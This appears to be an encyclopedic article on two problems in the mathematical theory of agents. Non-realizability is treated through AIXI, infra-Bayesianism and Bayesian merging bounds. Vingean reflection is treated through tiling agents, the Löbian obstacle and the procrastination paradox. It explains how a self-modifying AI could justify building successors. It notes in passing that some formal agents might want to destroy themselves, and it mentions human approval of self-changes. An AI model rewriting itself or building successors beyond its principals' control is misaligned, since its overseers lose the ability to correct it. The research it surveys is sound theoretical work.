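# Non-realizability and Vingean reflection: reasoning about worlds and successors larger than oneself

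## The larger world, the smarter successor and the claim that links them

Non-realizability and Vingean reflection are two problems in the mathematical theory of agents, which studies how a system could learn about its surroundings and act well in them. An agent faces non-realizability when none of its starting hypotheses about the world is true. Vingean reflection is reasoning that justifies an agent's trust in a successor, which is an agent it builds or becomes, without predicting the successor's exact choices. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than they are. Both problems require an agent to reason about something bigger than itself, but it is much less clear whether that makes them one problem.

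### A player and a machine

A slot machine with two levers can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A player pulls one of the levers each day, and the machine pays one coin or nothing. The player is the agent, and the machine is the environment, which is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every history of actions and observations. "Always pull right" is a policy, and so is "pull left until it fails twice in a row, then switch".

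The player has two hypotheses. Either the left lever pays 80 percent of the time and the right lever 20 percent, or the other way round. These form the hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the agent gives any credence. The prior is the weight the player puts on each hypothesis before the first pull, say one half each.

Now the player pulls left and wins a coin. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to this outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. "Left is good" gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and "right is good" gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. The expected utility of an action is its average payoff under those weights. Another pull on the left is worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 coins and a pull on the right 0.32, so a player who wants the most from the next pull chooses left again.

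Regret is the expected reward a learner loses by not knowing from the start which hypothesis is true. If left is the good lever, a player who knew it from the start would collect 80 coins on average in 100 days, so a learner who averages 75 has a regret of 5. Learning theorists try to prove that an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than time whichever hypothesis in the class is true, so that the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. Such proofs fail when there are traps, which are actions whose bad consequences can't be undone. If one of the two levers permanently jams the machine, and the player can find out which only by pulling it, no policy does well both when that lever is the left one and when it is the right one.

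So far the real machine has been one of the player's two hypotheses, which makes the setting realizable. Game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives non-zero probability to the true environment, or to the other players' true strategies. But suppose the cabinet contains a computer that runs a copy of the player's decision rule to predict which lever the player will pull, and pays only for the other one. Neither hypothesis describes that machine, so the setting is now non-realizable. A player with a fixed rule never wins a coin, and its beliefs swing between even odds and 80 percent confidence in the right lever.

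The player might also build a faster player to take its place at the machine. The successor's extra speed is useful only if the builder can't work out every pull in advance, so the builder needs some other reason to trust it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the puzzles facing an agent that lives inside its own environment, gives an everyday example. Someone about to visit a new city plans the driving route but not the individual steps, which are left to a later self.

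### AIXI, the agent outside the world

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal version of the player, AIXI. Its hypothesis class holds every computable environment, meaning every environment that a program could run. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler worlds count for more. After each observation AIXI discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. No program can carry out this calculation, so AIXI is larger than every world it considers, and its hypotheses don't include any world that contains a second AIXI.

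Demski and Garrabrant contrast AIXI with an agent that is part of its world. They imagine Alexei, who plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his head, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Emmy must be smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one exact model of it. She can also change herself, because she is made of the same material as everything around her. Existing theory describes Alexei, who does not have to reason about a world larger than himself or about a successor.

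### Two research traditions

One attempt to describe Emmy came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. There, in 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling, the property of an agent design that approves building successors of the same design. They also stated what they called the Vingean principle, that a parent has to reason abstractly about a successor smarter than itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains that a parent that could check what its successor would do in every scenario would already know all the successor's actions, so the successor would not be smarter in any way.

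Soares and Fallenstein started with formal logic. People already use formal proof when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent about to rewrite itself might need something similar. The question became what a parent agent could prove about its successor. Such proofs are limited by the Löbian obstacle, which is roughly that an agent cannot consistently trust everything proved by a reasoner as strong as itself.

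The other tradition is that of Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she dates the first statement of her programme to 2018. She too wants a general mathematical theory of agents and starts from AIXI's failings, but she uses tools from learning theory and counts a bound on regret as a good result.

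In 2018 Kosoy called one of AIXI's failings irreflexivity, meaning that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis that requires more computation than the agent has. Computing the universe requires more than any agent inside it has, so the truth is more complex than any hypothesis the agent can hold. She proposed allowing hypotheses that specify only some features of the environment and leave the rest open.

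The two groups knew each other's work. Demski read a draft of the 2023 agenda, and Kosoy cites his research with Garrabrant as a precursor to her own work on one problem.

### Three readings of one claim

One interpretation of the two traditions is that non-realizability has taken over the role that Vingean reflection used to play. How plausible this is depends on what "taken over" means.

On the historical reading, the claim is that researchers moved from one problem to the other. This depends on who worked on what and when, so it could be true even if the move was a mistake.

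On the containment reading, if the world, or a successor in it, takes more computation than the agent has, then no hypothesis the agent can run describes it exactly, and the prior cannot contain the truth. A successor is part of the environment, so a smarter one would be one instance of non-realizability among many, like the weather and the stock market. This reading does not imply that the missing hypothesis is the only reason successors are hard to trust.

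The equivalence reading holds that lacking a true hypothesis about the world and being unable to foresee a smarter successor's choices are the same problem, which implies that solving one would solve the other.

Containment could hold without equivalence. The builder of the faster player may have its complete source code on paper, which looks like a true hypothesis, and still lack the time to compute its next pull. Demski and Garrabrant allow for such an agent, which knows the true physics and initial state of its world but can infer the consequences only very roughly. This agent has the truth in its prior if having a hypothesis means being able to write it down, but not if it means being able to calculate what the hypothesis predicts. Much of the disagreement between the readings is about which definition to use.

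### Who connected the two problems, and in what words

The published agendas offer little support for the historical reading, because neither problem replaced the other at MIRI. Soares and Fallenstein listed the two concerns separately in 2014. They discussed which environments could contain a given agent, and what prior the agent should place on them, under realistic world-models, and gave Vingean reflection its own heading. Demski and Garrabrant kept the division five years later, placing realizability under world-models and Vingean reflection under "robust delegation", the problem of handing one's goals to a more intelligent successor.

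Kosoy did not make the move either, since her programme began with learning theory. In 2023 she named five key problems: limits on computing power, performance guarantees for particular environments, goals that concern things the agent never observes, the privileged place in the universe that AIXI-like agents give themselves, and a theory of which systems count as agents. Non-realizability comes under performance guarantees, next to traps, and trust in a successor is not one of the five. These documents show two lines of work running in parallel, though attention may still have drifted from one group's question to the other's.

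Containment fares better, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) states it most plainly. The essay, by Alexander Appel (who writes as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, introduces their theory of infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions that it judges by their worst case. Appel and Kosoy argue that as long as the environment is harder to compute than the learning algorithm, the algorithm cannot use any hypothesis that describes the environment perfectly. This is always the case for a general AI, because the world contains the AI and has room for even more complex agents.

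A successor smarter than its builder is presumably one of those more complex agents, though Appel and Kosoy do not single it out. They present the theory as a solution to non-realizability and mention reflection among the applications it has "more speculatively at this stage".

Demski and Garrabrant write that, to an embedded agent, the future self is "just another part of the environment". The sentence is part of their argument that building a successor with your goals and keeping your own goals stable are fundamentally the same task. They draw no conclusion there about what the agent's prior contains. A reader can combine the sentence with the 2020 argument to reach containment for successors, but Demski and Garrabrant do not make that inference.

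The literature points away from treating non-realizability and Vingean reflection as equivalent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayesian decision theory handles Vingean reflection badly because it assumes logical omniscience, the idealized property of knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. If a logically omniscient agent knows that its successor will act rationally, it also knows which optimal policy the successor will follow, so it has nothing left to take on trust. This explanation does not involve a missing hypothesis.

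In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein connected the two concerns through logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a known program. They wrote that reasoning about an environment that contains you is inherently a matter of logical uncertainty, and that an agent which reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about constructing successors. On their account, both problems needed the same theory, which did not yet exist.

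*Embedded Agency* also links the two problems causally. An agent too small to hold a full prior cannot learn just by ruling hypotheses out, as a Bayesian does. But Bayesian updating is the main account of how an agent stays unified over time, so that its actions on Monday do not work against its actions on Tuesday. Without it, Demski and Garrabrant warn, agents tend to end up in conflict with their future selves. The larger world is therefore one source of the trouble with successors, though the two problems remain distinct.

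Kosoy's remarks on self-improvement probably come nearest to the claim. In 2018 she expected a treatment of self-modification to become possible only after work on irreflexivity and on the assumed clean boundary between agent and world. She suggested treating the dangers of self-modification as traps, since changing one's own code can be irreversible, and having the agent at first only propose changes, with a human adviser deciding whether to make them. She also suggested that self-modification could be treated as a game whose players are all the possible modified versions of the agent, with one of them in control at any time. Performance guarantees proved for such games with her partial hypotheses would then have implications for self-modification. This connects the tools for non-realizability to the problem of succession, though only conditionally. She gave recursive self-improvement low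 priority and did not use the term Vingean reflection.

In 2023, Kosoy proposed metacognitive agents, which can run arbitrary programs and observe the outputs, and so form beliefs about computation itself. She describes metacognition as "a form of self-improvement" and the framework as closely related to MIRI's logical uncertainty. The setting is always non-realizable, because no computable hypothesis captures the whole truth about what programs do. If the outside world is computable, however, the agent can have an exact hypothesis about it and be unsure only of what that hypothesis implies.

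## Vingean reflection: trusting a successor without foreseeing its choices

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, had its complete source code but could not foresee its moves. If they could have, they would have played at least as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, generalizes this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

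Vinge encountered the rule as a novelist. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling his attempt to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

The proviso about perfect play excludes games like noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn the best moves and being cleverer gives no further advantage. One reader of the Arbital entry thought that chess computers might be another exception, because Deep Blue's calculation has finitely many steps and a person with enough paper could work through them by hand to find its exact move. This is true, but it would take far longer than any game lasts, and the reader granted that the principle might hold under a time limit. Vinge's principle is therefore about what a reasoner can work out before it has to decide, even if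 it knows exactly how the other agent works.

### Surer of the result than of the move

Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves but knew how it searched through possible continuations of the game. From this they could conclude that it was trying to win and was doing so effectively. As they made it stronger, they could predict less about its next move but be more confident of the result.

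Arbital's entry on Vingean uncertainty uses an imaginary chess machine, RandomBlue, to show how odd it is to expect a player to win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose someone playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its possible replies. If it has 20 legal moves and the person has no idea which it will choose, 5 percent each is reasonable. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On every turn the person assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

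A move that the opponent thought unlikely also probably has a strength the opponent missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. The person's belief about how the game will end therefore draws on what they know about how Deep Blue chooses, as well as on their beliefs about the individual moves.

An agent that builds a successor needs grounds for believing both that the successor will reason well and that it will reason towards the right goal. In a thought experiment on Arbital, people find a giant alien machine and infer from its pipes and superconducting cables that its makers were highly intelligent, but they don't learn what the makers ultimately wanted. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, knew its goal because they had written it themselves.

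MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, uses the term Vingean reflection for an agent's reasoning about its own future versions. Yudkowsky defines it more broadly, as any reasoning about a cognitive system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict, especially a system much like the reasoner itself. By his definition, a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute is doing Vingean reflection. The player can't know in advance what they will think, but wouldn't take the extra minute if they expected to use it looking for ways to lose.

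The more freedom the other system has, the more the reasoner has to take on trust. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general in charge of a whole war. Existing methods of program verification could show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general would have far more autonomy and room for clever strategies nobody had thought of, so checking its behaviour would be a different kind of task.

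Vinge's principle leads to the rule that a parent may mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are logical phrases such as "for every" and "there is". For example, the parent cannot predict that the successor will move its bishop, but it can state that for every move the successor makes, the successor will have shown that the move is acceptable. This statement covers the bishop move without identifying it. Arbital also applies the rule to the successor's observations and internal states.

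### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) built a mathematical model around this rule in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. The model uses formal proofs, although nobody expects a real AI to base all its behaviour on them. MIRI defended the approach by arguing that the principle requires abstract reasoning, and that proof was the best formal model of such reasoning then available.

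Suppose a computer controls the gates of a dam, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. It reasons in a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every proof. T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The computer takes an action b only if it has found a proof in T that b leads to G.

Now the agent considers handing the gates over to a faster controller with the same theory, the same goal and the same rule. Building the successor is an action like any other, so the parent needs a proof in T that building it leads to G. It can't go through the successor's gate settings one by one, so it has to argue in general terms:

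1. Whatever action b the successor takes, it will have found a proof in T that b leads to G.
2. If T proves that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. So whatever action the successor takes leads to G.
4. So building the successor leads to G.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the rule in the successor's code. Lines 3 and 4 follow by ordinary logic. This leaves line 2, the premise that what the successor proves is true. The parent needs this premise for all possible actions at once, because it doesn't know which one the successor will choose. If it knew that the successor would open gate three halfway, it could look for a proof about gate three instead of relying on the premise.

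Logicians call the general form of this premise a soundness schema. For every statement A, it contains the sentence "if T proves A, then A".

The sketch leaves out what the successor does when it finds no proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give their agent a default action for such cases, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, may propose another action, but it must attach a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple checker examines the proof, and the agent takes the default action if there is any mistake.

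The programmers can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default, as long as the theorems of T are true. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to approve a successor by the same argument that its programmers used to approve the agent. They assume the agent can prove that its action installs the successor and that the successor's default is no worse than the agent's own. Even then, the argument needs the premise that whatever T proves is true.

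### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that the agent can't have this premise in the form it needs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives the result for any consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Such a theory can prove "if A is provable, then A" only if it can prove A.

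When A is a false statement like 0 = 1, this is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "T is consistent", which no consistent theory of this kind can prove about itself.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few lines. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A" but does not prove A. Then the theory formed by adding "not A" to T is consistent. This larger theory proves that T does not prove A, because it proves both "not A" and "if T proves A, then A". But "T does not prove A" is equivalent to "T together with 'not A' is consistent", so the larger theory proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

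In the dam example, the parent can have the premise only for actions that T already proves safe, and for those it could have used the proof directly. To trust the successor in general, the parent would have to check each action itself, which it cannot do under Vinge's principle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

Adding the schema to T as an axiom does not help. A theory that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including that opening no gates during a flood keeps the reservoir from overflowing. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it would also prove every action to be at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

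Weaver illustrates how strange the obstacle is with a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in M's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved the one statement that would license M to act. M knows that the assistant reasons correctly, but it still can't act on the report. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a MIRI workshop, describes the same problem when an agent relies on its own past reasoning. An agent short of memory writes a theorem in a notebook, reads it a week later, and can conclude only that it once proved the theorem.

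An obvious repair is to let M act on "A is provable" whenever it could act on A. Weaver finds that this handles the assistant case but not some closely related ones. For example, M might show that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof, without being able to show that all of them are true. According to the workshop summary, the repair also does not remove the original obstacle.

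Weaver's own proposal adds the notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible, roughly, if it has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible. He avoids contradiction by leaving out the general principle "if A is assertible, then A" and by weakening the logic that applies to assertibility. If the axioms of the underlying theory are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. An agent could then treat assertibility as sufficient grounds for acting, though proving a statement assertible is weaker than proving it true.

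The obstacle also affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares argue that such a machine can't approve a successor that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any change is better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" for any action, including by luck the best one.

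### Seven rewrites

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give the successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 with the added axiom that everything T0 proves is true, let T2 be T1 with the same axiom about T1, and so on. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own soundness, so it doesn't prevent T7 from proving that T6 is sound. A parent that reasons in T7 can therefore complete the four-line argument for a successor that reasons in T6.

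That successor can build one with T5, and after seven rewrites the agent is down to T0 and can't justify another by the same argument. Starting from T1000 would only delay this. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, which is awkward in a design for self-improving agents. Fallenstein and Soares say this solution is not "particularly satisfactory", but it shows that trust in a weaker theory is logically possible.

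### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts too much fails in the opposite way. Suppose its only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, and it doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step, running the same code.

The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it sees no harm in waiting. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

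In Fallenstein and Soares's model of the story, pressing the button has a value of 1, and waiting has the value of whatever the next version chooses. The agent presses unless it can prove that waiting is at least as good. If it could assume that everything its successor proves is true, it could prove this and would wait. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't make that assumption, so it finds no proof and presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle is what makes the agent press, so removing the obstacle risks bringing the paradox back.

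In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on an alignment research forum, one contributor doubted that there was a problem to solve. The contributor argued that each version of the agent passes the task along, but nothing in the reasoning shows that the passing ever stops. In a finite universe, or with a built-in guarantee that every line of successors ends, the last version would have to press the button. This correctly identifies the faulty step, but a guarantee that the line ends also guarantees that the agent will at some point be unable to hand over to a successor, much as with the seven rewrites.

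The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs either. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that reasons with probabilities, partly to get around the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it puts off pressing the button in almost the same way. They take this as a sign that later frameworks will meet similar problems. The outlook for the Löbian obstacle itself is better. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

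### Designs that avoid both failures

Some proof-based designs lie between the two. Fallenstein discovered an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory can prove the next one trustworthy about a limited class of statements. These have the form "for every time t, a certain condition holds up to t", where a computer could check the condition for any given t. "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world" is such a condition if the environment is computable. Because the sequence is infinite, an agent that moves along it can justify as many rewrites as it likes. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can also take this form, provided that later rewards count for less and all the quantities are computable.

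The goal in the button story, "Somebody presses the button at some time", doesn't fit the form because it has no deadline, so no finite amount of watching could refute it. An agent that trusts its successors only about refutable statements therefore can't justify leaving the button to them.

The workshop summary describes two further designs that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, the "consistency waterfall" and "model polymorphism", and discusses why nobody was satisfied with them. In a waterfall design, each agent trusts a slightly different child but not an exact copy of itself, so at every step it has to turn itself into that child to remain trustworthy to its past self. This lets waterfall agents survive. According to the summary, without some such arrangement, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves because they can't prove that they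 will be safe in the future.

Model polymorphism lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals and only about future decisions. Suppose the agent faces a difficult choice and sees that a copy in the same situation has already chosen an answer. The agent can prove that the copy takes only safe actions, and using the copy's answer would save a lot of work, but the design doesn't allow this.

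A commenter on the summary thought that this refusal might be correct. If an infallible predictor tells the agent that it is about to take a certain action, the agent, knowing that it takes only safe actions, concludes that this one is safe and takes it. The predictor could have named any action, and nobody would have checked whether it was safe. The author then added the condition that the copy must have reached its decision without imitating anyone, or through a chain of copies whose first member did. The button story needs much the same condition, that some agent in the line actually does what the others are relying on.

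### Why the problem disappears on paper

Standard theories of rational choice have no Löbian obstacle and no quantifier rule, because they assume the agent is logically omniscient. Soares and Fallenstein explain this assumption with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner that doesn't know which machine is in the box may be unsure where the ball will come out. But standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner that does know the machine also knows which chute the ball will come out of, however complicated the machine is.

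A parent has the plans for its successor, which is a very complicated machine. An omniscient parent could use backward induction, starting from the last decision, working out the best choice in each possible case, and moving back one decision at a time. By the time it reached the present, it would have settled everything that any later version of itself will do. MIRI objects that expected utility maximization therefore fails to reflect the Vingean principle.

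The difference between Deep Blue and RandomBlue would also disappear. An omniscient opponent who knew Deep Blue's program would assign 100 percent probability to the move Deep Blue was going to make. A RandomBlue that drew its moves from those probabilities would always make the same move as Deep Blue.

The parent in the tiling model is more like the builder who has the faster player's source code but no time to compute its next pull. Löb's theorem prevents the parent from simply assuming that whatever the successor proves is true. Later theories such as logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, are attempts to describe reasoners in this position.

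### What a solution must deliver

Each of the designs above fails at least one of four requirements, or meets it only for a restricted range of goals or decisions. A full solution would have to meet all of them together:

1. The parent must not need an exact prediction. It may rely on how the successor chooses, but it can't work through the choices in advance, as backward induction does.
2. The parent's trust must be justified. An inconsistent theory would let it approve any successor, including a disastrous one, so the approval has to come from reasoning that would have rejected a bad design.
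3. The successor must keep the parent's goals and also act on them. Every agent in the button story wants the button pressed, and none of them presses it.
4. The approval must be repeatable without limit. The successor has to be able to approve its own successor on equally good grounds, without using up a stock of theories along the way.

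## Non-realizability: when no hypothesis in the prior is true

The parent in the tiling model has its successor's code and lacks only the time to run it. An agent in a non-realizable setting is worse off, because none of its hypotheses is true.

This is different from ordinary ignorance, in which the truth is among the hypotheses but has a low weight. Suppose the slot-machine player starts almost certain that the left lever pays 20 percent of the time, and gives a one-in-a-million chance to the truth, that it pays 80 percent of the time. Each win on the left multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by four, and each failure divides them by four. Wins will outnumber failures by ten after about 17 pulls, and four to the tenth power is slightly more than a million, so the odds will then be about even. A dozen more pulls will make the player nearly certain of the truth. But if the player had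 given the truth a weight of zero, no number of pulls would have helped, because updating multiplies weights and zero times anything is zero.

Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), calls a prior misspecified when it gives the true environment probability zero. If the hypotheses can be listed one by one, a prior that isn't misspecified has a grain of truth, however small. With a continuum of hypotheses, a setting can be realizable even though the prior has no grain of truth in the strict sense. For example, someone who thinks that a coin has a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely, gives probability zero to each exact bias, including the true one, say 0.7. Gelb still counts this prior as well specified, and the learner does find the bias.

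In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, "realizable" is often applied to hypotheses about something less than the whole environment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for a class of functions that contains the true optimal value function, which gives the best total reward achievable from each situation. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, use it for a class of policies that contains an optimal one. These conditions can hold when every hypothesis about the environment is false, and much of the theory of non-realizable learning is about when a false hypothesis is good enough. For example, if the levers really pay 70 and 30 percent, both of the player's original hypotheses are false, but "always pull left" is the best policy under one of them and also for the actual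 machine.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the classic result for the realizable case in 1962. It concerns two forecasters who watch the same endless sequence of observations, one who knows the true probabilities and one who is learning. The result assumes absolute continuity, which means that every event the learner gives probability zero also has a true probability of zero. Under this condition, the two forecasts merge with probability one, meaning that the largest disagreement between them about any event shrinks towards zero as the observations accumulate.

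"Any event" includes claims about the whole infinite future. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of the hypothesis that all ravens are black. If the hypothesis is true and the learner's prior has a grain of truth, the learner's probability for it approaches one, even though the learner has seen only finitely many ravens at any time.

A grain of truth is enough for absolute continuity. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the learner's probability for any event is at least w times the true probability, so the learner gives zero probability only to events whose true probability is zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is also essentially necessary for this kind of merging.

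The person with the coin of unknown bias fails the condition. If the bias is 0.7, the long-run share of heads is certain to be exactly 70 percent, but this person gives that claim probability zero after any number of flips. Leike notes that no learner can merge in the strong sense with every possible bias. The person's forecasts for the next few flips do converge to the true probabilities. This is called weak merging, and it is enough for betting on the coin.

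Gelb points out that, for an agent that acts, the theorem only guarantees that the agent's predictions will come to match what happens while it follows its own policy. The agent may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had behaved differently. The theorem also doesn't specify how long this takes.

### A loss bound without a true hypothesis

A Bayesian learner with no true hypothesis is still guaranteed not to predict much worse than its best hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant suggest thinking of the hypotheses as experts and their weights as the learner's trust in them.

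The guarantee uses log loss. A forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened loses log(1/p). With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so the forecaster loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if it was 1/2 and two bits if it was 1/4. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities given to each observation in turn, so the loss on the sequence is the sum of the losses on each observation.

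The prior weight of hypothesis h is w(h), the probability that h assigns to a sequence of observations e is h(e), and the probability that the Bayesian learner assigns to e is M(e).

1. The learner averages its hypotheses by weight, so M(e) is the sum of w(h) × h(e) over all of them.
2. No term in that sum is negative, so M(e) ≥ w(h) × h(e) for any single h.
3. Taking logarithms and changing the signs, which reverses the inequality, gives −log M(e) ≤ −log h(e) − log w(h).
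4. The left side is the learner's total loss and −log h(e) is the total loss of h, so the learner's loss exceeds that of h by at most −log w(h).

If a hypothesis has weight 1/1024, the learner can fall at most ten bits behind it, however long the sequence of observations is. In AIXI's prior, a program of ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so AIXI falls at most ℓ bits behind that program. This bound holds wherever the observations come from. Demski and Garrabrant argue that AIXI therefore predicts about as well as any computable predictor in any world, and so doesn't necessarily assume that the world is computable.

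However, all the learner's hypotheses may be bad. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time or that it does so 20 percent of the time, but the coin actually alternates between heads and tails. Both hypotheses give each pair of flips a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so each loses about 132 bits in 100 flips. The learner loses the same amount, as the bound allows. Someone who gave heads and tails equal chances on every flip would have lost only 100 bits, and someone who knew the pattern, none.

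The same inequality is much more useful when the truth is in the prior. Leike considers a true hypothesis that predicts every observation with certainty and so has no loss. Whenever the learner guesses wrong between two outcomes, it must have given the right one a probability of at most a half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in a million, the learner can make at most 19 wrong guesses in total.

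If the prior doesn't contain the truth, there may be no limit on how much more a predictor loses than someone who knows the truth. For any predictor, Leike describes a sequence in which every outcome is one that the predictor gave a probability of at most a half. The sequence follows a rule, so someone who knew the rule would predict every outcome correctly, but the predictor loses at least one bit on each. The slot machine that predicts the player's choice and pays only if the player pulls the other lever works in much the same way.

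### One learner and three coins

Gelb follows a single learner through three sequences of coin flips. The learner assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at first. Bayesian updating then reduces to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next flip a probability of heads equal to

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2).

If the coin has a fixed bias, the share of heads approaches that bias, and so does the forecast. If the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, no hypothesis in the class is true, but the forecast approaches one half, which is the best approximation in the class. The learner gets the overall share of heads right but never learns the pattern.

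In the third sequence the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the end of each block, Laplace's rule gives these forecasts:

| Block just finished | Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast that the next flip is the same again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| 2 tails | 3 | 1 | 3/5 = 0.600 |
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 |
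| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 43/65 ≈ 0.662 |

By the end of each block, the forecast approaches 2/3 for the outcome that does not occur in the next one. The learner then favours the wrong outcome for about a third of that block: the first three flips in the block of eight tails, the first 11 in the block of 32, and the first 43 in the block of 128. Because the blocks grow, each spell of error is longer than the last.

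The learner's hypotheses ignore the order of the flips, so the probability it gives to a sequence depends only on the number of heads, and it can't detect the blocks. Its loss is still close to that of its best hypothesis. With a continuum of biases the bound is slightly weaker, and after n flips the learner has lost at most log(n + 1) bits more than the best fixed bias. On the first 127 flips it loses about 120 bits, hardly better than the 127 bits it would lose by always giving heads and tails equal chances.

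### Beliefs that never settle

Even when no hypothesis in the prior is true, the posterior (the weights after updating) sometimes concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) describes early results by Robert Berk that establish this for independent observations under fairly strong conditions. The closest hypotheses are those with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with a hypothesis instead of the true distribution.

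But two hypotheses may be equally close to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, discuss a learner who has two equally wrong hypotheses about a fair coin. If these are 80 percent heads and 20 percent heads, each head multiplies the odds between them by four and each tail divides the odds by four. A difference of ten between heads and tails is ordinary after 100 flips, and it makes the odds about a million to one in favour of one hypothesis. With more flips, the difference will eventually be ten in the other direction, and the learner will be just as sure of the other hypothesis.

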